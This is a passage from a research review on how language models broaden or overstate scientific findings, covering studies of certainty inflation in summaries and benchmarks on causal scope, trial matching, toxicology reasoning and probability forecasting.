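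Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model always or almost always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. They recommend 0 for important work, though most people can't change the temperature in an ordinary chat window. They also suggest that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this.

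### Tests of newer models

More recent tests measure related problems rather than scope itself. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models preserve the certainty of a claim. "The drug may help youths" and "the drug helps youths" differ in certainty but cover the same people, so a model could do badly on this test and still report a study's population and dose correctly. But overstating certainty and leaving out the limits of a study both make a finding look more useful than it is.

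The researchers had models rewrite 397 scientific findings, each a single sentence, as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version expressed more certainty. Results for the largest model tested from each of three companies were mixed:

| Model | More certain than the original | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

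GPT-5.4 weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them, so not all newer models tend to exaggerate. These rates are rough because people often disagree about how certain a text is. When 129 people compared pairs of texts, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, GPT-5.4-mini's judgments matched the group's average better than a typical person's did.

Changes in certainty were less common when models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, but they could build up over repeated paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made 20% of these sentences more certain in its first paraphrase. After it paraphrased its own output four more times, 40% were more certain than the originals. The wording of a finding could similarly become more certain as it passes from an abstract to a model's summary, then into a report that another model summarizes.

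Belem and colleagues also found that setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion, mostly by making claims more certain. This is the opposite of Peters and Chin-Yee's result. The two studies differed in the models, the length of the texts and the kind of error. Nobody has worked out which difference is responsible, so a temperature of 0 isn't yet a dependable remedy.

Prompts worked better in this study. The researchers added three instructions one after another: to keep the meaning, to avoid unsupported content and to preserve the original certainty. Across five models, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The first two instructions reduced both overstated and understated certainty, but overstatement remained more common. Only the third made the two errors about equally common. Naming the property to preserve therefore seems to help more than a general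 request for accuracy.

A smaller study, *Faithful by Design* (2026), examined clinical trial summaries that three newer models wrote for different audiences, including patients. On a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful, the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, the worst of six categories. This score is limited evidence that models overgeneralize, because one person scored all 51 examples and a claim can be missing from the trial record without being too broad.

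The other is an informal check in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. Grawitch gave Peters and Chin-Yee's own article to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the three original prompts, and the overgeneralizations did not reliably appear. Grawitch rightly calls this an anecdote, since it involved a single article and no systematic coding. Repeating the original study on current models would be a much better test, and the study's materials are public.

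### Is a broader claim a mistake?

Grawitch's main objection is that the study doesn't show whether a summary's broader claim is wrong. The study measures only how faithful the summary is to the source's wording, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge. This objection would apply even if every model still behaved like LLaMA 3.3 70B.

A summary can overgeneralize from a study and still make a claim that other evidence supports. Suppose a trial's abstract says that a statin reduced heart attacks among the participants, and a model's summary says that statins reduce heart attacks. The summary counts as an overgeneralization because it replaces a past-tense result about the participants with a general claim in the present tense. But many large trials support the broader claim, and a doctor who acted on it would usually be right.

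Suppose researchers test an exercise program on 40 university students for four weeks and conclude in their abstract that exercise improves sleep in adults. A summary that repeats this conclusion is faithful to the abstract and contains no error under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, even though the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

The second situation may be common. Only 20 of the medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, but 88 of the 100 from the other journals did. Some of those conclusions were surely justified, but nobody checked which. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites an earlier study of trials whose main outcome showed no significant effect. About 60% of the trials' abstracts contained "spin", meaning they presented the results too favorably.

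Grawitch argues that abstracts are deliberately cautious and that authors generalize much more freely in their discussion sections. On this view, readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so comparing it with an abstract makes ordinary interpretation look like error. This description of abstracts fits the medical ones better than the others. It also conflicts with the results of *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), which used an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles stated their main result in each section. In six of eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. These ratings are limited evidence because they come from one model and measure how strongly a result is stated, not how broadly, but they don't support the idea that abstracts are the most cautious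 part of a paper.

Peters and Chin-Yee's strongest reply is that a user who asks only for a summary wants to know what the text says. If a model adds findings from other research, the reader can't tell which claims this study supports. The expert summaries also show that writers can summarize an article without broadening its conclusion, at least for clinicians. And the appeal to readers' expectations is weak for the accuracy prompt, where the user asked the model not to introduce errors.

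Someone making a decision needs to know whether the evidence supports a conclusion, and a summary can match its source without establishing that. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press article about the study, confuses matching the source with being correct. It reports that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study found conclusions that were broader than the source, and some of those may be accurate. A good summary would state what the study found and then, separately, how far the finding is likely to extend and why.

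### Comparing a claim with its evidence

Checking whether an abstract itself overstates the findings requires comparing it with the rest of the paper. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for machine-learning research. It takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, finds the relevant passages, figures and tables, and scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). A claim can be too broad, such as a general conclusion based on a few experiments, or too strong, such as one that calls an observed pattern a proof.

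They collected 872 papers from two major conferences, using only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Eight open models identified 10,641 claims and voted on which passages were relevant to each. The models then scored the claims from the paper alone and again after reading each peer review. The reviews raised the average score by only 0.028 but made the models agree more with one another. As a check, two people with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (0.62, where 1 is perfect).

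The researchers then used these scores to fine-tune smaller models, which means training existing models further on examples of one task. They judged each model by how closely its scores matched the average from the eight annotating models. On their measure, 1 means identical scores, and scoring consistently too harshly or too leniently lowers the result.

| Model | Agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|
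| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5-mini without training | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text and figures | 0.58 | 0.15 |

A small trained model therefore did better than a larger untrained one. But with an average error of 0.15, the system can't reliably distinguish a claim that deserves a score of 0.2 from one that deserves 0.3. The target scores also came from language models, one of them a larger member of the same Qwen family. Apart from the check on 30 claims, the results show that a small model can learn to imitate a panel of models, but not whether it judges evidence correctly.

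James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim about how a language model's internal representations move during training, and kept the evidence the same. The system gave a score of 0.85 to the version that said "we formally prove", because the paper contained experiments and no proof. It gave 0.1 to a version that said the observations "suggest" the movement is one of several processes.

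The scale can't record a claim that is too weak, so training a model to minimize the score would teach it to hedge everything. The system also uses only evidence inside the paper, so it would probably mark the statement about statins as overstated if that statement came from a single trial. But it might catch the sleep study's claim about adults, which a comparison of summary and abstract would miss.

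### How broadly people and models read the same sentence

Whether a generic misleads anyone depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 432 people, including 192 laypeople, defined as having at most an undergraduate degree. Most of the rest were psychologists or biomedical researchers. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how credible it was and how widely it applied, the latter on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Peters and colleagues also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and collected 50 responses from each.

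The table shows how the ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may therefore mean something narrower than a lay reader understands, and both models' interpretations are broader still. The differences in breadth from laypeople are modest, at half a point or less, but DeepSeek and the biomedical researchers are a full point apart.

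Switching to the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, helps some readers more than others. Across all groups, it lowered ratings of how widely a claim applied by 0.36 points, but it affected psychologists much more than laypeople, and laypeople more than the models. The gap between psychologists and DeepSeek grew from 0.85 points for generics to about 1.6 points for past-tense claims. Peters and colleagues conclude that past-tense reporting may do less to prevent overgeneralization by the public than many people assume. The switch does seem to have little downside, since participants found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics.

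The survey didn't separate ratings of what a sentence means from ratings of how general the finding is, so someone who says that a claim applies to all people may be describing the sentence or may believe that the finding is that general. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing other research, so some of its high ratings may be correct. The survey also covered only two models.

Models may also judge a whole paper differently from a single sentence. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on papers about microbes and cancer. When the models' ratings of the strength of evidence differed from the experts', GPT-5's tended to be slightly lower and Gemini 2.5's slightly higher. The fact that ChatGPT-5 readily accepted isolated claims is therefore weak evidence about how it would judge a study it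 had read in full.

### Less hedging since ChatGPT

Papers themselves may become less cautious if researchers use language models to write them. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared 16,754 machine-learning papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with 28,192 submitted afterward. In the abstracts, hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, a drop of 22.8%, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. With an average abstract of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

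Jang and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with language models removing expressions of uncertainty. They argue that if the field's norms had become bolder, assertive words should have increased too. Stock phrases also became much more common after 2022, which suggests that many authors were using models. For example, the share of abstracts containing "existing methods often" rose about tenfold.

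Comparing two periods can't show why hedging declined. The researchers didn't know which authors had used a model, and they didn't adjust for changes in what the papers were about. The decline appeared separately at two conferences, so a changing mix of conferences doesn't explain it. But hedging may have been falling before ChatGPT existed. Thelwall cites a study of the journal *Science* that found a decline between 1997 and 2021. The argument about assertive words is also weak, because reviewers could come to dislike "may" without wanting more of "demonstrate".

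Better evidence would come from checking whether the decline in hedging sped up after 2022 or was concentrated in papers full of the new stock phrases. A stronger experiment could randomly assign authors to edit their abstracts with or without a model. Even then, fewer hedges would not necessarily mean broader claims, because an abstract can say without hedging that a method worked on three particular datasets.

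### Why models might broaden claims

Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested some of them, mostly for certainty rather than scope.

| Explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Distortion persists at temperature 0, where little or no randomness remains |
| Shortening the text | Differences in length don't fully account for inflated certainty |
| The model's own belief in the claim | Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between belief and distortion |
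| Imitation of human writing | Indirect evidence only |
| Raters' preference for confident answers | Tests on question answering, none on summaries |
| Loss of earlier skills during later training | None |

Models may have learned to overgeneralize from human authors, who do it too, but imitating science journalists doesn't seem to fully explain the behavior. When Belem and colleagues applied their measure to news reports that people had written about the same findings, 24% differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44% to 75% of the rewrites by the five models in their main test. They warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and different goals. The models also changed the certainty of sentences they were only asked to paraphrase, where the conventions of news writing shouldn't apply.

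The other leading explanation is that, late in training, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind these raters prefer. If raters like confident, widely applicable answers, the model will learn to give them. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite found that models began to favor expressions of certainty after this stage, and that the human ratings used for training were lower for answers that expressed doubt. That research used question answering, so it doesn't show that models do the same when summarizing papers.

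Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for this explanation in ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a preview version when they tested it and overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. But one model is weak evidence, and a preview version may already have had this kind of training. The Claude models were also trained on comparisons between answers, yet their summaries stayed closest to the originals. If raters' preferences are responsible, the effect must depend on what the developer asks raters to reward.

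Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt did harm because models have something like the human tendency to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this. Belem and colleagues also used a prohibition, telling models to avoid unsupported content, and it reduced distortion, so prohibitions don't always backfire.

Peters and colleagues add that models may write generics because they rate generics as highly credible. ChatGPT-5's answers fit this explanation, since it chose a generic as the best way to report a finding 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek's fit less well, because it also rated generics as far more credible than laypeople did but usually preferred "this study suggests", as most people did.

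The explanation based on raters would be fairly easy to test. Developers of open models often publish versions from before and after this stage of training. Researchers could have both versions summarize the same abstracts, giving the earlier one a few examples to show it what to do, and count how often each broadens or narrows a conclusion. If both broadened claims equally often, the cause would have to lie earlier, probably in the text the model was first trained on.

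## Tests on causal problems, patients and chemicals

A model can copy a study's limits into a summary without knowing which of them matter for a new population. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that knowledge with CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that covers 15 common problems in causal analysis, including four that concern external validity.

For each problem they simulated five datasets, 75 in all, each with more than 500 rows. They also wrote five versions of each question, with fewer hints in the harder ones. In one problem, an example of Simpson's paradox, a drug looks helpful overall but harms both the young and the old. They name the variable to adjust for in the easiest version, but ask only whether the drug affects recovery in the hardest.

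The models answered in two conditions. In the direct-answer condition, they worked from the raw data without running code. In the other, they saw ten rows, wrote a program to analyze the full dataset, and interpreted its output. GPT-4o graded each answer against a list of points that the models hadn't seen. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | External validity, direct | External validity, with code | All problems, most hints, direct | All problems, no hints, direct |
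|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 19% | 21% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 9% | 20% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 26% | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 49% | 38% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 29% | 46% | 46% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 44% | 51% | 61% | 18% |

The newest of these models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025, and far stronger ones have replaced them. The direct scores were a harsh measure even then, because full marks often required regression coefficients, which few statisticians could work out by eye from 500 rows. When o4-mini could use code, its score on the questions without hints rose from 18% to 33%.

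Even that figure mixes two abilities, because an answer to the hardest version loses points for leaving out confidence intervals or subgroup comparisons that weren't mentioned in the question. A low score may mean that the model couldn't identify the problem, or that it could but didn't bring it up.

Three doctoral students in statistics checked GPT-4o's grading of 150 answers. Their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points, and by 5% on external validity. Close agreement was easier to reach on external validity because most answers scored so low there. A grader who gave every direct answer zero would have differed from GPT-4o by only about 17 points.

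In a side experiment, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink called either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. Under each name, one dataset showed that the drink was good for people and another showed that it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus good and UltraSugar bad whatever the data showed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink good every time. All three got two of the four cases right, but they would have scored zero if credit required getting both datasets under the same name right, because none changed its answer when only the data changed.

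### Noticing a difference between populations

The four problems on external validity use different stories. The scores below are averages over all ten models.

| Problem | What the data contain | Direct | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Intensity of a school program and test scores, in populations A and B | 18% | 30% |
| Change over time | Invitations and sign-ups, in two periods | 18% | 35% |
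| Moderation | Drug dose, severity of illness and relief of symptoms | 11% | 36% |
| Domain shift | Drug dose, frailty and fall in blood pressure, at ages 30 to 50 and 50 to 70 | 20% | 21% |

For population shift, a model gets full marks if it estimates the program's effect in populations A and B, compares the two estimates and explains what the comparison means for applying the result elsewhere. But the data include test scores from both populations, so the model can estimate the effect in B by running a regression on B's data and never has to infer it from A's.

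Suppose, with invented numbers, that each weekly hour of the program raises scores by 5 points in A and by 2 points in B. A model that reports both figures and warns against using A's in B satisfies the rubric. Without B's test scores, the item becomes a problem of transportability. If the program helps poor pupils more, and pupils from similar homes gain equally in both places, the analyst can reweight A's results to match B's household incomes and get 2. If B's teachers deliver the program differently, reweighting gives the wrong answer, and there may be no formula that gives the right one. A model can't tell which of these is true just by noticing that B is richer.

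Du and colleagues' own simulation belongs to the second kind. The population label determines which equations generate the scores, so a selection diagram would show an S node pointing at the outcome. Without B's scores, the correct verdict would be that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and a model couldn't tell this from A's data. A model could therefore get full marks on the item as written and still get the version without B's scores wrong, for example by quoting A's 5 points. That version is the usual one in practice, because a school district considering a new program has no scores from it yet.

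The domain-shift problem comes closer. It concerns an individual, such as a 65-year-old, and the rubric gives credit for recognizing that the answer depends on frailty and for requesting missing information. However, the data still include outcomes for people of that age. No model scored above 29% on this problem, with or without code. Code barely changed the average score, though it helped on the other three problems, so calculation was probably not the main obstacle. Each score seems to rest on only about 25 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

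### Causal benchmarks since CLadder

*RAudit* (2026) describes the scenarios in CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, as puzzle-like and far from the settings where people use models. Du and colleagues compared their own benchmark with CLadder and three other early ones, and found that none of the four covered population shift, change over time or transportability.

Later benchmarks are more realistic, but none of those below appears to include questions about an effect in a population where nobody measured the outcome. In *InterveneBench* (2026), which uses 744 social-science studies, models propose a design for measuring a policy's effect. Sawarni and colleagues took their questions from 73 published papers and three textbooks. CauGym, the set of training and test problems in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), has seven types of question, including direct and indirect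 effects, but none of them is about transporting an effect to another population.

*CausalDS* adds credit for declining to answer, which a test of scope would need. A model reads a story about a simulated system and receives data from that system. If the causal diagram behind the story doesn't determine the effect, the correct response is to abstain. A model gets no credit for abstaining when an answer exists, so always abstaining is a poor strategy.

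Current models vary widely on the tasks scored as right or wrong, which include decisions to abstain. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 81%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and Claude Fable 5.1 69%. Safety filters blocked some of Fable's answers, so its score understates its ability. Each of the three runs had only about 34 such tasks, but Astra's lead is too large to be luck. Evidently, at least one current model can usually tell when a diagram gives no answer.

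Each scene in *CausalDS* comes from a single causal model, so its diagram has no S nodes. The *CausalDS* software could produce transport questions with little extra work. Each question would ask for the effect in a copy of a scene that has one mechanism changed and its outcomes removed.

### When the model can run its own experiments

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let models collect their own evidence. In the harder of their benchmark's two parts, a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward has started to perform badly. The model can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommends a fix and explains the cause. A fix works if it recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

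GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43% of 54 simulated systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. A simple procedure that ranks controls by their correlation with the outcome and tests the top ones found nearly as many working fixes as Astra, though it couldn't explain them well.

The systems hide nine kinds of causal structure, and several resemble problems of scope. The table shows how often the recommended fix worked.

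| Structure | What a working fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Running experiments instead of trusting records that leave out some units | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Dose window | Finding a dose that is neither too low nor too high | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Competing causes | Fixing two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | Treating only the subgroup that benefits, and also fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

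The failures in the last row may come from having to fix two causes at once, rather than from effect modification. In the third row, models almost never fix both causes, even though there are no subgroups. In three cases with subgroups, Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right rule for them but failed because it left out the other cause. A version with subgroups and only one cause would show which of the two tasks causes the failures.

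Finding the right dose was a more general difficulty. The GPT-6 models tested moving a control that mattered in the helpful direction in almost 90% of cases, but they tried a working fix in only about half of their investigations. Their failed recommendations most often left out a second control or used the wrong dose. When any model had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time.

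None of this requires transport, because a model can test a dose on a fresh batch from the same system. A doctor can't do that with 3 mg of dulaglutide. Chen and colleagues also assign causal roles at random, so that knowledge of real greenhouses doesn't help. That is sensible for testing experimentation, but a test of scope has to let models use background knowledge, because it often justifies leaving out an S node. A designer could allow experiments in one greenhouse, describe how a second differs, and ask for a recommendation for the second.

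The benchmark's easier part shows that performance depends heavily on whether the model has to choose the question itself. When the question specified which effect to examine, 9 of 17 models answered at least 96% correctly with at least one version of the surrounding software. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models in that part but almost never repaired a system in the harder part.

### Matching patients to trials

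Medicine has a large literature on whether a patient fits a trial, which sounds like a question about scope. Checking medical records against a trial's entry criteria takes staff a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) covers 31 such studies from 2020 to 2025. All of them concerned enrollment. They looked for trials that suit a patient, patients who suit a trial, or single criteria that a patient meets.

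*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents a more recent system, VERDICT. A language model translates the trial's criteria into logical conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. If the record doesn't mention a condition, a stated policy can supply the missing value. A solver (ordinary software for checking logic) then decides whether the patient qualifies and finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

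On 363 pairs of patients and trials with official human judgments, VERDICT reached an F1 score of 0.83 with GPT-5-mini as its language model, 0.80 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.74 with Qwen2.5-7B. These scores were 0.04 to 0.10 higher than those of the best systems that used language models without a solver. On another 552 pairs, VERDICT reached 0.90 with GPT-4.1, but a panel of GPT-5 judges had supplied most of the labels for those pairs. The patient records in both sets were synthetic.

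With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT's judgment differed from the official one on 59 of the 363 pairs. The researchers traced 31 of these, just over half, to information missing from the record, which VERDICT filled in with different assumptions from those of the human judges. Only 10 came from misreading the text.

They also tested whether ordinary language-model matchers gave their real reasons for rejecting a patient. If a model rejected someone for weak kidneys, for example, they edited the record to show healthy kidneys and asked again. The best matcher reversed its decision in 65% of cases and the worst in 27%. A clinician judged about a fifth of the edits invalid, which could explain some of the failures. But even if the best matcher had failed on every invalid edit, it would have reversed its decision on only about 81% of the valid ones.

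### Eligibility and benefit

A perfect matcher would still not tell a doctor whether a trial's result applies to a patient.

| Patient | Eligible? | What the trial implies |
|---|---|---|
| A boy at the 84th percentile of body mass, considering dulaglutide | No | His blood sugar would probably fall about as much as the participants' did |
| A woman whose kidneys were too weak for RALES, considering spironolactone | No | The low rate of hyperkalemia in the trial doesn't apply to her |
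| A man who meets every RALES criterion, at a clinic that seldom tests blood | Yes | The low rate doesn't apply to him either |

Investigators may exclude people because the drug could be dangerous for them, because they live too far away to attend appointments, or because they take a second drug that would make the comparison harder to interpret. A matcher must enforce all of these criteria, but only some involve effect modifiers. Morrison and colleagues note that, even for enrollment, requiring a patient to match every criterion can exclude people whom a trial might accept in practice.

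Eligible patients can also differ from the people who enrolled. Older people, minorities and people in rural areas are often underrepresented in cancer trials, according to Morrison and colleagues. Suppose a trial has no upper age limit but only 4 of its 1,000 participants are over 85. An 87-year-old is eligible, and overlap technically holds, but the trial contains almost no evidence about people that age.

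The right way to handle missing information also depends on the task. Someone screening records for a trial can reasonably assume that a patient doesn't have a disease the record never mentions, since the trial's staff will check before enrolling anyone. But a doctor about to prescribe spironolactone should order a blood test if the record doesn't mention kidney function, because wrongly assuming it is normal could kill the patient.

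None of the matching studies includes the doctor's question. Among the benchmarks above, the closest test is the CausalPitfalls item about a 65-year-old. A better test could start from VERDICT's output, which identifies the criterion that keeps a patient out. Clinicians could then judge whether that criterion changes the treatment's effect, and models could answer the same question. The editing test would also work here. If a model answers that a result doesn't apply because a patient has weak kidneys, its answer should change when the case is edited to give the patient healthy kidneys, but not when it is edited to move the patient closer to the hospital.

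### Chemicals without doses

*ToxReason* (Park, Jang et al., 2026) tested whether models can explain how a chemical harms the body. It used adverse outcome pathways, in which toxicologists describe harm as a chain of causes. In one, a chemical activates the glucocorticoid receptor, the liver burns less fat, and fat builds up until it damages the organ. Steel's process tracing needs this kind of knowledge to identify the steps at which two populations might differ.

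The test covers 193 chemicals. A model receives each chemical's structure and laboratory results for similar molecules. It must identify which proteins the chemical activates or blocks, describe the steps that follow, and predict harm to the liver, heart or kidneys. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the explanations from 0 to 10 against the reference pathway.

| Model | Predicting the organ (average F1, %) | Explanation |
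|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B distilled version | 66 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 62 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B with one worked example | 69 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning | 63 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 71 | 5.6 |

GPT-5.1 gave the best explanations of any model without special training or examples, but predicted the organ less well than GPT-5 or the DeepSeek model. All the prediction scores are less impressive than they look, because every chemical in the test harms at least one of the three organs. Based on the number of chemicals that harm each organ, a program that always named all three would score 53, which is higher than Llama 3.1 8B's score.

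The last two rows compare ways of training the same model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate explanations that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for about 5,200 chemicals, but hardly improved. In reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers for each chemical, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored well if it had the correct format, identified the correct proteins, and followed the steps of the reference pathway in order.

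Some of the gain that Park and colleagues credit to reinforcement learning may come from extra training examples. Before that stage, the model had also learned from explanations for about 30,000 other examples, which the fine-tuned version never saw. They don't report the model's score between the two stages. One worked example in the prompt, without any training, produced most of the improvement in both columns.

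The model's explanations also matched the reference steps much better after training, scoring 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.48. This score was one of the rewards, so an increase was expected. The better organ predictions are stronger evidence because no reward scored the organ separately, although the reference pathways do end in harm to an organ.

ToxReason's items don't specify a dose, length of exposure or route into the body. Park and colleagues use concentration only to build the data, counting a chemical as active on a protein if it reaches half its maximum effect below 10,000 nanomoles per liter in a laboratory test. ToxReason therefore measures knowledge of hazards, not of risk at a given exposure. For example, one of its pathways runs from blocking the enzyme COX-1 to kidney failure. Ibuprofen blocks COX-1, but most healthy people who take a few tablets for a headache come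 to no harm.

The dose-window systems in *ACED* test whether a model can find a good dose by trial and error. In *TrialDesignBench* (2026), models design Phase I trials, the early studies done to find a tolerable dose, mostly of cancer drugs. Every model it evaluated fell short of the expert-checked reference designs. Planning how to find a dose is a different skill from judging what existing results imply about an untested dose.

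The mouse experiment described earlier, in which two curves fitted the same results, could supply such a test. Testers could first ask a model what share of mice would develop liver damage at 60 mg/kg, which lies between two tested doses. The curves predict 21% and 20%, so "about a fifth" is a good answer. Testers could then ask about 2 mg/kg, where the curves disagree and the model should explain that the data aren't enough to determine the share. In a third question, they could add evidence about how the liver handles low doses and check whether the model's answer changes.

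## Training models to weigh evidence by how far it applies

Developers could train a model to judge scope better if they could check its judgments against results from the setting where the evidence is being applied. Clinical research offers few such checks, because nobody repeats a trial in every clinic that uses the drug. There are many more in laboratory biology, where researchers have tested the same drugs on dozens of kinds of cancer cells. A developer can show a model the results for some kinds, ask it to predict the result for another, and check the prediction.

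In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind called EDB-Bio. It has 96,000 questions, or episodes, for training and 6,000 for testing. A third of the questions ask how a drug changes a gene's activity in a particular line of cancer cells. Another third ask whether a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow, which laboratories test by disabling the gene. The rest ask whether a genetic variant is linked to a trait in human cohorts.

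Each episode states a hypothesis, gives up to 16 results from related studies, and asks for the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. Someone has already done the direct test, but the model doesn't see its result. In one episode, the hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in HCT15, a line of bowel cancer cells. The model receives seven results:

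| Relation to the hypothesis | Drug and cells | Change in SGMS2 activity |
|---|---|---|
| Same drug, different cells | Belumosudil, lung | +78% |
| Same drug, different cells | Belumosudil, another bowel line | +11% |
| Drug with the same mechanism | Artesunate, skin | No clear change |
| Different drug, same cells | Adenosine, HCT15 | No clear change |
| Unrelated (three results) | Other drugs and cells | No clear change |

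Both belumosudil results are evidence against the hypothesis, and a model trained on EDB-Bio estimated a 20% chance that it was true. In the withheld test, belumosudil raised the gene's activity by 47%, so the hypothesis was false.

Expert bioinformaticians ranked the kinds of evidence by how closely they bear on the hypothesis. For drugs, results for the same drug in other cells come first. Next are results for drugs with the same mechanism, results for other drugs in the same cells, and a summary of the drug's effect on all genes in those cells. Unrelated results, which make up more than a third of the evidence on drugs, come last.

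The prompt labels how each result relates to the hypothesis, so the model only has to judge how much the differences matter. That is still the harder part of judging scope, and the causal benchmarks described earlier left it out because they supplied outcomes from the target. EDB-Bio's episodes don't record drug concentrations, so if two results disagree because of the dose, no model can tell.

### Scoring a probability

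EDB-Bio scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. The average over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better. The 20% forecast about belumosudil scored 0.2² = 0.04. If the hypothesis had been true, the forecast would have scored 0.8² = 0.64. Half of EDB-Bio's hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

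The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the probability she believes. Suppose hypotheses of a certain kind turn out to be true 70% of the time. Someone who always gives them a probability of q will score, on average,

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a model's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.25 if it says either 50% or 90%. Hedging by 20 points therefore gets the same penalty as exaggerating by 20 points, which makes a scoring rule like this attractive for teaching models to judge how far evidence applies.

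AUROC measures how well a model ranks hypotheses. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can rank perfectly and still get a poor Brier score. If half the hypotheses were true, and the model gave every true one 30% and every false one 10%, its AUROC would be 1, but its Brier score would be (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

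### Untrained models

In July 2026, Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which both now have successors. The models ranked hypotheses much better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

The way the benchmark was built probably explains much of this. In the original data, only about 9% of drug measurements show a significant change, and cells depend on a gene in about 10% of the pairs tested. Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half would be true. A model whose forecasts reflect how rare such effects are, but not this selection, will give low probabilities and score worse. The results on genetic associations fit this explanation. That data comes from a catalog of mostly positive findings, and Opus 5 scored 0.202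 on it, clearly better than the constant forecast.

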